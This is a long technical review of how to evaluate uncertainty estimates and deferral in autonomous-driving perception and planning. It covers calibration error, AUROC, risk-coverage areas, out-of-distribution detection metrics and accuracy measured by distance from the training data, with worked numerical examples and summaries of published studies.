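Counting every unfamiliar input as an error makes sense when a digit classifier is shown letters, or when an object on the road fits none of the model's classes. It makes less sense for a roundabout, which a planner may drive correctly without having trained on one. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) treats the two cases separately. It measures accuracy on inputs that have changed but still fit a known label. For inputs that fit no label, it examines the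 spread of confidence and entropy, and plots accuracy against confidence for mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one mixture, a classifier of newsgroup posts also received text from an unrelated collection. Ensembles again had the best curve, while two methods that model uncertainty only in the last layer did worse than an ordinary network.

### Comparing the curves of two models

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, object that the curve depends too much on the confidence values themselves. Engineers can change these values by dividing all raw scores by a constant T, the temperature, before applying the softmax. With two classes and a score gap of 3, confidence is 0.953 at T = 1 and 0.818 at T = 2. The model gives the same answer either way, but at a threshold of t = 0.9 the frame counts only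 towards the T = 1 curve, so two copies of a network that differ only in temperature can have different curves.

Their remedy is to plot accuracy against the share of inputs rejected, a type of plot that dates from 2009. We can then compare both models when each defers on, say, a fifth of its frames. On the accuracy-versus-confidence curve, if only 20 frames have a confidence above 0.99, a single error changes the accuracy at that threshold by five percentage points, so it helps to also plot the number of frames above each threshold, as Ovadia and colleagues do.

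### Calibration

To measure how far a model's confidence is from its actual chance of being right, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and average these differences:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

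Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. Suppose the 1,000 frames form two bins, with a mean confidence of 0.97 above the threshold and 0.70 below it. The differences between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.09, so ECE = 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.058. The maximum calibration error, which is the largest difference in any bin, is 0.09.

Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an old 5-layer one on photographs in 100 classes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. They say large networks become overconfident partly because they learn to label almost all their training examples correctly, after which training can still reduce the loss by raising confidence. They recommend choosing the temperature T on a separate set of labelled examples, which removed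 most of the gap between confidence and accuracy in their tests. Those examples came from the same distribution as the training data.

The correction does not carry over reliably to unfamiliar data. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths to two sets of photographs. Networks with an adjusted temperature had a low ECE on clean and slightly distorted images, but their ECE grew considerably as the distortion increased. Ensembles did better, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit. In a test on shifted advertising data, the adjusted probabilities were worse than the unadjusted ones.

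A model can have an ECE of zero and still be unsafe to trust. For example, a model that is 95% accurate on 900 familiar frames and 45% accurate on 100 unfamiliar frames is right on 855 + 45 = 900 of the 1,000 frames. If it reports a confidence of 0.9 on every frame, its ECE is zero, but its overconfidence gap on the unfamiliar frames is 0.45. No confidence threshold can separate the unfamiliar frames from the familiar ones, because every frame has the same confidence.

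### AUROC for errors

Deferral depends more on the order of the confidence scores than on their level. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well this order separates correct predictions from wrong ones. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means the order is no better than random, and 1 means every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one. If we know only whether each of the 1,000 frames has confidence above or below 0.9, the AUROC is 0.70.

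AUROC doesn't measure how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model is right on 60% of frames and every correct answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1. But if the vehicle has to act on 80% of frames to be useful, at least a quarter of those actions will be based on wrong answers.

Ashukha and colleagues add that nobody should compare these AUROC values between models, because each model makes different errors and its AUROC therefore measures a different sorting task. Suppose retraining fixes all 78 errors below the threshold in the 1,000 frames and leaves every confidence value unchanged. Accuracy rises from 85.8% to 93.6%, and the errors above the threshold stay the same. But AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.39, because retraining removed the errors that were easy to detect.

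### The risk-coverage curve and its area

The risk-coverage curve reflects both the model's accuracy and how well its confidence ranks the inputs. It plots selective risk, the error rate among accepted inputs, against coverage, the fraction of inputs accepted. For the 1,000 frames, selective risk is 8.0% at 80% coverage and 14.2% at full coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

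A model can have a low area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) even when its confidence is useless. If a model has 99% accuracy on a test set of mostly familiar scenes and its confidence is random, its selective risk is 1% at every coverage, so its AURC is 0.010. A model with 85.8% accuracy that ranks every error below every correct answer has an AURC of 0.142 + 0.858 · ln 0.858, or 0.0106. The first model has the slightly lower AURC, but its confidence will give no warning if it encounters a district full of roundabouts.

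In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) criticise the weight that AURC gives to the most confident errors. With 1,000 frames sorted by confidence, an error in first place adds about eleven times as much to the area as an error in 500th place. They propose replacing selective risk with the share of all inputs that the model both accepts and gets wrong. At t = 0.9, this is 64/1,000, or 6.4%, instead of 64/800. An error in first place then counts only twice as much as one in the middle. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, follows from the accuracy a and the AUROC for errors:

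AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The AUGRC for the 1,000 frames is 0.046, compared with 0.071 for random order and 0.010 for perfect order. Lower is better, so the fall to 0.038 after the retraining described above is an improvement, even though AUROC got worse.

Confident errors arguably deserve extra weight in driving, since a fallback will never catch them, but that weight can fall on labeling mistakes. On a set of small photographs, Traub and colleagues found that AURC ranked one method above another that was more accurate and ordered its predictions better by confidence. The main reason was a handful of confident errors among the second method's 446 errors. Most of the images behind such errors were ambiguous or mislabeled, so the extra weight had gone largely to annotators' mistakes. In a comparison of 13 ways of scoring confidence, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the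 three best methods on five of six datasets.

Neither area reflects how harmful an error or a deferral is. Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, study models that either predict a number or abstain for a fixed penalty. They prove that calibration error, the area under a related curve and error-detection scores cannot consistently rank such models by the value of their decisions. These metrics bin or rank inputs, so each input's contribution depends on the others, even though the loss from acting on one input does not. They propose averaging the value of the decisions over a plausible range of penalties.

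In a case study of selling wind power, expected calibration error (ECE) tended to rank models in the wrong order. Its median rank correlation with the actual payoff was −0.24. The new measures reached 0.16, which is better but still weak. For the measure closest to a yes-or-no decision, 90% of values fell between −0.16 and 0.38. None of the case studies involved driving.

### The ideal curve and why models fall short of it

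Perfect ordering sets an upper limit on what deferral can achieve. If a model has accuracy a at full coverage, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

Accuracy at full coverage was 85.8% (a = 0.858). If the model's confidence ranked every correct prediction above every wrong one, accuracy would be 100% at 80% coverage and 95.3% at 90%. Actual accuracy at 80% coverage was 92.0%.

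*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) bounds this gap by the sum of five terms. The first is the error that even the best classifier makes because some inputs are ambiguous. The second is included because the network may be too simple for the task, and the third because its confidence may rank errors above correct answers. The fourth is sampling noise from a finite test set. The fifth covers imperfect training and any difference between training and test data. The terms influence one another, so the sum shows where to look for improvement but not exactly how much each term contributes to the gap.

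Label ambiguity alone can make the gap large. In one study, a language model answered a set of exam questions, and the area between its curve and the ideal one was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest. A planner would face a similar penalty at a junction where several manoeuvres are reasonable but the recording holds only one.

Correcting the confidence values without changing their order leaves accuracy at any given coverage unchanged, and so also the gap, because the vehicle still accepts the same frames. Adjusting the temperature can change the order when there are three or more classes, because confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. For example, an input with raw scores of (−2, −3, −3) has higher confidence than one with scores of (0, −0.1, −3) at T = 1 (0.576 against 0.512), but lower confidence at T = 3 (0.411 against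 0.428). Such swaps are rare. In tests on photographs in 100 classes, adjusting the temperature reduced ECE but hardly changed the gap, while an ensemble of five networks reduced both.

The gap also widened as test data became less like the training data, on increasingly distorted photographs and on tissue images from a different hospital. Deferral by confidence therefore becomes less effective as conditions become less familiar, which is when a vehicle most needs it. The analysis treats all errors as equally serious and leaves the rejection of out-of-distribution inputs to future work.

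### AUROC for unfamiliar scenes and the 95% threshold

Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a model separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In this use, AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input has a higher OOD score than a random familiar one. Hendrycks and Gimpel's figure of about 95% for unrelated photographs is an example. Ashukha and colleagues accept using it to compare models, because the same inputs count as unfamiliar for every model. But this AUROC does not take the model's errors into account.

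Testers also report the false-positive rate at 95% detection. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar scenes, then measure the share of familiar scenes it flags by mistake.

A detector can score well on both measures and still always miss the same kind of scene. Suppose 95% of the unfamiliar scenes score higher than every familiar scene, and the other 5% score lower than all of them. The AUROC is 0.95 and the false-positive rate at 95% detection is zero. If that 5% is the roundabouts, the vehicle will enter each of them without a warning, unless the threshold is set so low that it also flags every familiar scene.

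Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that papers differ in which class they call "positive". Some set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and report how many unfamiliar ones it lets through (missed dangers). Others use the same name for a figure that counts familiar inputs wrongly flagged as unfamiliar (needless alarms).

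The paper mainly argues that a deployed system has to choose a threshold before it knows what it will encounter, whereas a benchmark that fixes detection at 95% can set a new threshold for each unfamiliar dataset. It compares ODIN, which derives its score from softmax confidence, with SNGP. Both models were trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The table shows how many unfamiliar images each one missed when a single threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of familiar images.

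| Unfamiliar images | ODIN: AUROC | ODIN: missed | SNGP: AUROC | SNGP: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (mixed objects) | 99.1% | 4.3% | 97.4% | 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.9% | 11.4% | 99.1% | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.9% | 50.9% | 99.1% | 5.0% |

ODIN's AUROC of 89.9% on house numbers sounds respectable, but at this threshold it missed half of them.

### AUTC: rewarding a wide gap between scores

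AUROC also ignores how far apart the scores are. If all familiar scenes score between 0.50 and 0.51 and all unfamiliar ones between 0.51 and 0.52, the AUROC is 1, but a threshold that is off by 0.01 either flags everything or flags nothing. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). For OOD scores between 0 and 1, they plot the share of false alarms and the share of misses against the threshold, and average the areas under the two curves:

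AUTC = (area under false alarms + area under misses) / 2

A perfect detector that scores every familiar input 0 and every unfamiliar input 1 has an AUTC of 0, while random scores give 0.5. For each model in the comparison, the number of misses changed most with the threshold on the datasets with the highest AUTC. For ODIN on house numbers, moving the threshold cut misses from 50.9% to 17.0%, but the detector then raised false alarms on 19.6% of familiar images.

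AUTC depends only on the difference between the mean scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so a detector that separates the two perfectly can have a worse AUTC than one that doesn't. This follows from its definition, because the area under the false-alarm curve equals the mean score of the familiar inputs, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the mean score of the unfamiliar inputs. A detector that gives every familiar scene 0.3 and every unfamiliar scene 0.7 has an AUTC of 0.3, although any threshold between those scores separates them perfectly. A detector that gives familiar scenes 0, nine tenths of unfamiliar scenes 1 and the remaining tenth 0 has a better AUTC of 0.05, although it misses that tenth at every usable threshold.

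In a milder example from the published comparison, SNGP had a better AUTC than ODIN on Tiny ImageNet (26.4% against 33.6%) but missed more than three times as many images at the same rate of false alarms. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also note that AUTC weighs misses and false alarms equally, changes when the scores are rescaled, and favors extreme scores even where moderate ones would be better calibrated. They recommend reporting it with the error rates at one fixed threshold, chosen without the unfamiliar data used in the final test.

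### Familiar and unfamiliar scenes in one average

The accuracy-versus-confidence curve has two further limits, and both come from pooling the scenes. Its height depends on how many OOD scenes the testers include. Let r be their share of the test set, and let c and A be the coverage and accuracy at threshold t within each group. Then

A(t) = [(1 − r) · c_fam · A_fam + r · c_ood · A_ood] / [(1 − r) · c_fam + r · c_ood]

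Suppose that at t = 0.9 a model accepts 80% of familiar frames with 95% accuracy, and half of the OOD frames with 40% accuracy. If 1% of the test frames are OOD, A(0.9) is 94.7%. With the same model, it falls to 91.4% at 10% OOD and 73.8% at 50%. In the test on digits and letters, where every answer on a letter is wrong, no model's accuracy at full coverage can exceed 1 − r. A curve from such a test can rank models on the same mixture, but it does not predict accuracy on a road where unfamiliar scenes are more or less common, so a threshold chosen from the curve may not give the expected accuracy there.

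Pooling can also hide a complete failure of confidence on unfamiliar scenes. Suppose the mixture has 900 familiar frames, with 90% accuracy overall, and 100 OOD frames, with 40% accuracy both above and below the threshold, so confidence does not predict correctness there. The pooled curve still rises, from 85.0% at full coverage to 91.4% at t = 0.9, partly because confidence predicts correctness on the familiar frames and partly because the threshold removes a larger share of the OOD frames. Of the 50 OOD frames that remain, 30 are wrong, but those 30 make up less than 4% of the 770 accepted frames.

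The 800 confident frames in the first example could contain a group like this, and neither their 92.0% accuracy nor any finer division by confidence would reveal it. Testers can draw separate curves for familiar and unfamiliar frames if they have a rule for telling them apart. A distance score provides such a rule, and because it is a number, testers can also use it to see how accuracy changes between the two extremes.

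## Distance-aware accuracy: how it is defined and computed

The name "distance-aware accuracy" has no settled definition. The most direct reading is accuracy as a function of the distance score d(x). Testers divide the test inputs into bands by their distance from the training data and compute, for each band b,

A_b = correct predictions in band b / all predictions in band b

Several published measures have similar names but use "distance" for something else.

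### Three meanings of "distance"

In perception research, distance usually means metres from the vehicle to an object. *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) introduces a "distance-aware" metric for models that map the road around a moving vehicle. Lines far from the vehicle are harder to place, so the metric divides the surroundings into rings and measures how far the predicted lines lie from the true ones within each ring.

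Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, reduce this kind of distance to a single number, the farthest point at which a detector is still reliable:

PCD = max{x : P(y > y_min) > p_min}

x is the distance to the object in metres, and y is the detector's confidence multiplied by the intersection over union of the predicted and true outlines. y is assumed to be normally distributed, with a mean and standard deviation that vary with x. Suppose y has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1 at 70 m. It then exceeds 0.5 with probability 0.84, so 70 m passes if p_min is 0.8. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the probability is 0.69 and 70 m fails. In daylight tests of one detector, heavy rain shortened the PCD substantially.

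*Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) asks models simple questions about objects 5 to 50 m away in traffic images, such as which way a pedestrian is walking. The best model averaged about 60%, compared with about 85% for a small group of people. The possible answers are almost equally common at every distance, so a model cannot score higher at one distance by favouring one answer. Bands of d(x) need the same balancing, because the mix of classes may differ between near and far bands.

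None of these measures depends on the model's training data. A pedestrian 5 m away in a costume that appears in no training image is physically close but far from the training data. A lorry 80 m ahead on a motorway is close to the training data if the model trained on many lorries like it.

Distance can also mean how far a wrong answer lies from the right one. *BaBE* (2023), a paper on fairness, notes that accuracy is not always the best measure when the answers lie on a scale, and suggests using the expected distance between the true value and the estimate instead. *The "Sprekend Nederland" project and its application to accent location* (2016) proposes a similar error measure for locating speakers by their accent. For a planner, displacement error is such a measure. Testers who don't want to choose a cut-off between right and wrong trajectories can report the mean displacement error in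 each band of d(x) instead of A_b.

### Accuracy in each band and at each confidence

Band accuracy leaves out the model's confidence. The overconfidence gap brings it in:

G_b = mean confidence in band b − A_b

Testers can also draw a separate accuracy-versus-confidence curve for each band:

A_b(t) = correct predictions in band b with confidence ≥ t / all predictions in band b with confidence ≥ t

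Here are the 1,000 frames of driving video from the earlier example, now divided by distance as well as confidence:

| Band | Right, confidence ≥ 0.9 | Right, confidence < 0.9 | Right, all frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 588 of 600 (98%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 658 of 700 (94%) |
| Middle | 108 of 120 (90%) | 44 of 80 (55%) | 152 of 200 (76%) |
| Far | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |
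| Total | 736 of 800 (92%) | 122 of 200 (61%) | 858 of 1,000 (85.8%) |

The totals are unchanged, but 40 of the 64 confident errors are in the far band, which contains only a tenth of the confident frames. If those 80 far frames have a mean confidence of 0.95, their overconfidence gap is 45 percentage points, even though the pooled accuracy above the threshold is 92%.

The confidence threshold also does little to keep the vehicle from acting on far frames. It accepts 80% of them, compared with 60% of the middle frames. Within the far band, confidence hardly separates right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC for errors is 0.53 there, compared with 0.73 in the middle band, 0.80 in the near band and 0.70 for all frames.

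If the vehicle deferred on all far frames and all low-confidence frames, 696 of the remaining 720 labels would be right, an accuracy of 96.7% at 72% coverage. In the earlier example, raising the confidence threshold to 0.95 gave 96% accuracy at only 60% coverage. A distance score can add this much only when, as here, errors are concentrated far from the training data and confidence does not reflect that.

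### The steps of the calculation

1. Choose the space and the formula before looking at any errors. One option is the mean distance to the 25 nearest training frames, measured between features from the network's second-to-last layer.
2. Fit the score on the training data by computing and storing the features of the training frames. Then score some familiar frames that the model did not train on. Training frames cannot serve for this, because each one is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero. The held-out frames should come from whole drives left out of training, since consecutive frames of one drive are almost identical.
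3. Fix the edges of the bands using the held-out familiar frames. "Near" could mean below the 90th percentile of their distances, "middle" between the 90th and 99th, and "far" above the 99th.
4. Score the test frames, then count the predictions and the correct predictions in each band, above and below each confidence threshold.
5. Give an interval for every accuracy.

With the edges in step 3, about 1% of frames from familiar roads fall in the far band. In the example, 10% of the test frames do, so that test set has a much larger share of distant frames than ordinary driving on familiar roads would. Bands with equal numbers of test frames would avoid small groups, but "far" would then mean only the most distant third of the test set. Even a test set recorded entirely on familiar roads would have a third of its frames in the far band.

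For step 5, suppose k of n independent predictions are right and p = k/n. The Wilson interval, which remains usable for small groups, is

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the confident near frames it runs from 96.5% to 98.9%, and for the confident far frames from 39% to 61%. For the 20 far frames with low confidence it runs from 22% to 61%, so the example cannot show whether low confidence means anything in that band.

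### Four imagined models

Distance awareness, as Liu and colleagues define it, is a property of a model's uncertainty. Distance-aware accuracy measures its answers. Four imagined models make the difference clear. All of them are right on 94% of near frames and have a mean confidence of 0.94 there, but they differ in the far band:

| Model | Far accuracy | Far mean confidence | Far gap | Distance aware? |
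|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 0.94 | 0 | No |
| B | 94% | 0.50 | −44 points | Yes |
| C | 48% | 0.50 | +2 points | Yes |
| D | 48% | 0.90 | +42 points | No |

Model A is as accurate on unfamiliar frames as on familiar ones, so its confidence need not fall. It would fail a test of distance awareness, although it is the best of the four. Model B is just as accurate but would keep deferring decisions that it gets right. Model C is often wrong far from its training data, but its confidence falls too, so a threshold can catch many of its errors. Model D is the dangerous one because it is often wrong far from its training data and stays confident. Its far band matches the 1,000 frames.

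Testers need both band accuracy and the gap, because they can't distinguish A from B, or C from D, by band accuracy alone, and they can't distinguish A from C by the gap alone, since both gaps are close to zero. Even with both numbers, a small gap in the far band shows only that confidence is right on average. Model C's confidence may not distinguish the 48% of frames it gets right from the rest.

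### The closest published metric

Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, combine accuracy, confidence and distance in one number. They define the proximity of an input as

D(x) = exp(−mean distance to the 10 nearest neighbours)

The distances are between features from the second-to-last layer, and the neighbours come from a held-out set of familiar examples. D(x) is close to 1 where such examples are dense and falls towards 0 where they are sparse. The proximity-informed expected calibration error (PIECE) then compares accuracy with confidence among inputs that have the same confidence and the same proximity:

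PIECE = E |P(correct | confidence, D) − confidence|

The model described earlier that reported a confidence of 0.9 on every frame had an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. If proximity separates its familiar frames from its unfamiliar ones, its PIECE is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09. Xiong and colleagues prove that PIECE is never smaller than ECE and that the two are equal only if no errors of opposite sign cancel across proximity levels.

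Because PIECE averages over the bands, it can also be low when the far band is badly calibrated but little cancels out in the ECE, so it cannot replace the table of bands. Suppose the confident frames in the example have mean confidences of 0.975, 0.96 and 0.95 from near to far, and the others have 0.70 in every band. The ECE is still 0.058, and PIECE is only 0.064. Almost all the miscalibration is overconfidence, so little of it cancels out, and the 45-point gap applies to only 8% of the frames.

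PIECE is most informative after the confidence values have been adjusted. On a text-classification task, temperature scaling cut ECE from 4.56% to 0.50%, but PIECE only from 4.73% to 2.22%. This difference would be expected if a single temperature corrected confidence on average but left the model overconfident in sparse regions and made it underconfident in dense ones.

Xiong and colleagues also tested 504 image classifiers to see whether accuracy at the same confidence differed between dense and sparse regions. They divided the images into five groups by proximity, then matched images from the densest and sparsest groups by confidence. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant for more than 80% of the models (72% after correcting for the number of tests). Much of the problem seems to come from memorisation. In sparse regions, accuracy was 31.7 points higher on training images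 than on held-out ones, compared with 0.6 points in dense regions.

Matching by confidence is worth copying in driving tests because it shows how much information distance adds to the model's confidence. Among the confident frames in the example, accuracy differs by 48 points between the near and far bands. But the sparse images in the 504-model test were still ordinary members of a familiar dataset, so the result applies more to rare inputs than to unfamiliar ones.

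### Feature distance on road images

In a study at Hyundai, *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020) measured distance and accuracy on real road images to learn which new images were worth the cost of labelling by hand. Using a segmentation network trained on 16,549 images from fisheye cameras, they computed the Mahalanobis distance between the features of each new pixel and those of training pixels of the same class. They averaged these distances over each class in each of 2,186 test images.

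Segmentation quality fell as distance rose. The rank correlation between distance and intersection over union was −0.72 for road surface, −0.61 for road markings, −0.56 for vehicles and −0.46 for lanes. For road markings, an image also counted as wrong if its intersection over union was below 0.5. Among the 55% of images closest to the training data (the near band, in this report's terms), only about 5% were wrong, so accuracy was about 95%.

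The correlations do not show that unfamiliarity caused the errors. The most distant images had complex shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night, while the closest showed mostly bare road. A network might do worse on crowded night scenes even after training on thousands of them. Kim and colleagues also did not compare distance with the network's confidence, and low confidence might have identified the same images.

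### A distance check for estimating accuracy

Measuring accuracy in a band requires labels, which a vehicle on a new road does not have. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Roschewitz and Glocker, 2023) uses distance to improve an existing method of estimating accuracy without labels on the new images. That method sets a confidence threshold on labelled familiar images so that the share of images below it equals the model's error rate. The share of new images above the threshold is the estimated accuracy. For example, if a model is wrong on 10% of familiar images, the threshold is set so that 10% of those images have lower confidence. If only 75% of new images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

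This estimate is too high when a model is confident about unfamiliar inputs. Roschewitz and Glocker therefore add a second condition. An image counts as correct only if its confidence is above the confidence threshold and its distance from the training data is below a cutoff. The distance is the mean distance in feature space to the 25 nearest training images, and the cutoff is the 99th percentile of that distance for held-out familiar images. In effect, the method splits images into two distance bands and assumes an accuracy of zero in the far one.

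That crude assumption worked well on most of the 13 tasks tested. For models trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, the average error of the accuracy estimate fell from 49.5 to 17.4 points. Where the new photographs closely resembled the old ones, it fell from 1.9 to 1.4 points. A version with a separate distance limit for each class reduced the error by a median of 30%. The check did not help on animals photographed by camera traps, where the held-out set lacked some species, which gave a poor distance limit.

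The improvement is indirect evidence that accuracy is low far from the training data, since counting distant images as wrong would otherwise have made the estimates worse. It does not show how accuracy changes with distance, and none of the tasks involved driving. In the example of 1,000 frames, the same assumption would treat 48 correct answers as wrong. Roschewitz and Glocker acknowledge that the estimates can be much too pessimistic under extreme shifts, such as from photographs to sketches and cartoons, but they would rather underestimate accuracy than overestimate it.

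### Pixel distance and a "safe" limit

Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, use a distance directly to decide when to hand control to a human. They trained networks to steer in a driving simulator, then changed the brightness of recorded frames by adding a constant between −120 and +120 to every pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. At +80 a network could barely follow the recorded steering, and at +120 it clearly could not. Sikar and Garcez treated shifts of up to 40 in either direction as safe.

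To express this limit as a distance, they compared the brightness histograms of two images. Let P(v) and Q(v) be the shares of pixel values equal to v in each. The overlap is

H = Σ_v min(P(v), Q(v))

which is 1 for identical histograms and 0 for histograms with nothing in common. The rule is to accept the network's steering if the overlap between the camera image and a random training image is above 0.40, and otherwise to give control to a human.

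In their results for 20 pairs of frames, this score separates safe shifts from unsafe ones poorly. Each pair consists of a reference frame and a second frame, which they shifted. All 40 images with shifts of 80 had an overlap below 0.40, so the rule would reject them all. But it would also reject more than a third of the 40 images with shifts of 40, which are safe by the paper's standard. The overlap was as low as 0.26 for a safe shift and as high as 0.38 for an unsafe one, so no threshold could separate the two completely. In half of the pairs, shifting the second frame by 40 in one direction brought it closer to the reference frame than leaving it unshifted.

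Using a single training frame to represent the whole training set is part of the problem. A frame of dark tarmac differs in brightness from a frame with a lot of sky even when both are familiar, and measuring the distance to the nearest training frames would account for that. Histograms also discard the position of every pixel, so shuffling a street image's pixels would not change its overlap with any other image. An unfamiliar roundabout in ordinary light could therefore easily pass as familiar.

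### Metres to the nearest training drive

Distance from the training data can also be geographic. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, measured how far each test scene in the NAVSIM benchmark is from the nearest training scene and found that 89.6% are within 4 m. On this measure, almost the whole benchmark belongs to the near band, so the published averages are weak evidence of how a model performs in new places.

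To find out how much this matters, they divided the same recordings again so that the training and test areas hardly overlap. They then trained each planner once on each division and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. With the new division, the PDM score, which is out of 100, was 6.1 points lower for DiffusionDrive, 3.8 for Latent TransFuser and 3.4 for DrivoR. It was 1.5 points lower for a network that received only the vehicle's own motion and so could not recognise a place.

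The loss was concentrated in places that the original training drives had passed. For DiffusionDrive, it was 6.9 points where an original training drive had passed within 5 m in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere. When Poh and colleagues plotted the loss against distance to the nearest original training drive, it was largest within 2 m, and beyond 5 m they could not distinguish it from zero. Models trained on the original division also drew parts of the road that no camera could see, which is strong evidence that they had memorised the places.

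This design removes much of the ambiguity in the Hyundai study. Both versions of a planner face the same scene, so the difference between their results comes from their training data and not from how crowded a junction is. The curve shows how much one version gains from having seen a place, so it isn't distance-aware accuracy, which would show how well a version drives at each distance. A difference of zero beyond 5 m could mean that both versions drive well there or that both drive badly. The comparison also leaves out the planners' uncertainty, so it can't show whether a planner would give any warning when it can no longer rely on its memorised map.

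Poh and colleagues report that another team had earlier removed Pittsburgh from the training data and found no drop for DrivoR on a test that includes artificially re-rendered scenes. When Poh and colleagues repeated the removal with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on recorded scenes, both planners lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. Because the planners and the scenes both differed, the two results do not settle whether memorised places matter on re-rendered scenes.

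### Thin far bands

Scenes far from the training data are rare in ordinary driving, so the farthest distance band, which matters most, usually has the fewest examples. To estimate an accuracy near 50% to within five percentage points, testers need about 384 independent frames from that band. If 1% of frames fall in it, they have to label or search through about 38,400 frames to find that many.

Frames from the same drive are not independent, which makes the real requirement higher. Suppose the 80 confident far frames come from four visits to roundabouts, with 20 frames each, and the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from one visit is ρ = 0.5. The effective number of frames is

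n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ] = 80 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 7.6

where m is the number of frames per visit. The interval for the far accuracy then widens from 39–61% to about 21–79%. Poh and colleagues allow for this with a bootstrap over whole drives. They draw drives at random with replacement, recalculate the result 2,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the values.

Estimates from small groups of scenes are imprecise, as in Poh and colleagues' Las Vegas data. In that city, 3,223 scenes had an original training drive nearby, and DrivoR's difference for those scenes was 1.9 points, with an interval from 1.2 to 2.8. Only 41 scenes had no original training drive nearby, and the difference for those was −8.5 points, with an interval from −18.5 to 0.5. Poh and colleagues treat the Las Vegas figures as uninformative.

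Small groups also distort measures that add up absolute gaps, such as PIECE. In a group of 20 independent frames with a true accuracy of 70% and a confidence of exactly 0.70, chance alone produces an average gap of about eight points. These gaps can't cancel because they are added as absolute values, so a well-calibrated model looks miscalibrated, and finer bands make this worse. Xiong and colleagues, who use the gap in each group to correct the model's confidence, apply only half of the measured correction by default because estimates from small groups vary so much.

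Testers can merge bands, but a broad far band might combine wet roads, where a model does fairly well, with roundabouts, where it fails. They can also fill the far band faster by collecting more scenes of a chosen kind, but its accuracy then depends on which kinds they chose.

### The choice of distance

Every result also depends on the choice of d(x), though the distance formula may matter less than the feature space in which it is computed. Kim and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with a density estimate based on the same features and found that the two ranked the images almost identically, with correlations above 0.98. Roschewitz and Glocker found that nearest-neighbour distance generally worked better than Mahalanobis distance, but that using either one improved the estimates on all but one dataset.

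Changing the space can change the result. Suppose we divide the same 1,000 frames by brightness instead, and the frames with unfamiliar layouts are spread evenly over the new bands. Every band would then have about 92% accuracy above the confidence threshold. The curve would be flat, although the model is still wrong on half of the confident frames with unfamiliar layouts. A flat curve therefore shows only that the error rate above the threshold does not vary with the chosen distance. A developer who tried ten distances and published the flattest curve could make almost any model look robust, which is the reason to fix the distance before looking at the errors.

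Two models are hard to compare if each model's distance comes from its own features, because their far bands then contain different frames. Suppose one network maps roundabouts to the same features as ordinary junctions, while another keeps them separate. Roundabout errors count against the first network's near band and the second network's far band, so the first may appear to do better far from its training data. For a fair comparison, testers can compute d(x) for both models in a space independent of both, such as map positions, measurements of road layout or the features of a separate network. The models must also share the same training data, or "far" will still mean something different for each.

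## Unfamiliar, wrong and dangerous: what detectors of unusual scenes find

A distance score measures how unfamiliar a scene is, but a vehicle defers because its model may be wrong, and an error matters mainly because it can lead to a crash. In many ordinary situations, unfamiliarity, error and danger don't occur together, although developers often expect one score to predict all three. They do occur together when a planner meets a roundabout it has never seen and drives straight across it.

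A billboard with an advert unlike anything in the training images makes a scene unfamiliar, but it does not change the lane, the traffic or the correct steering. A network can also misread a type of junction that is common in its training data, for instance by mistaking the next lane's green arrow for its own. Some errors are harmless, such as labelling a distant hedge as a building, which does not change the drive. A familiar scene can be dangerous even when every output is right, as when another driver runs a red light.

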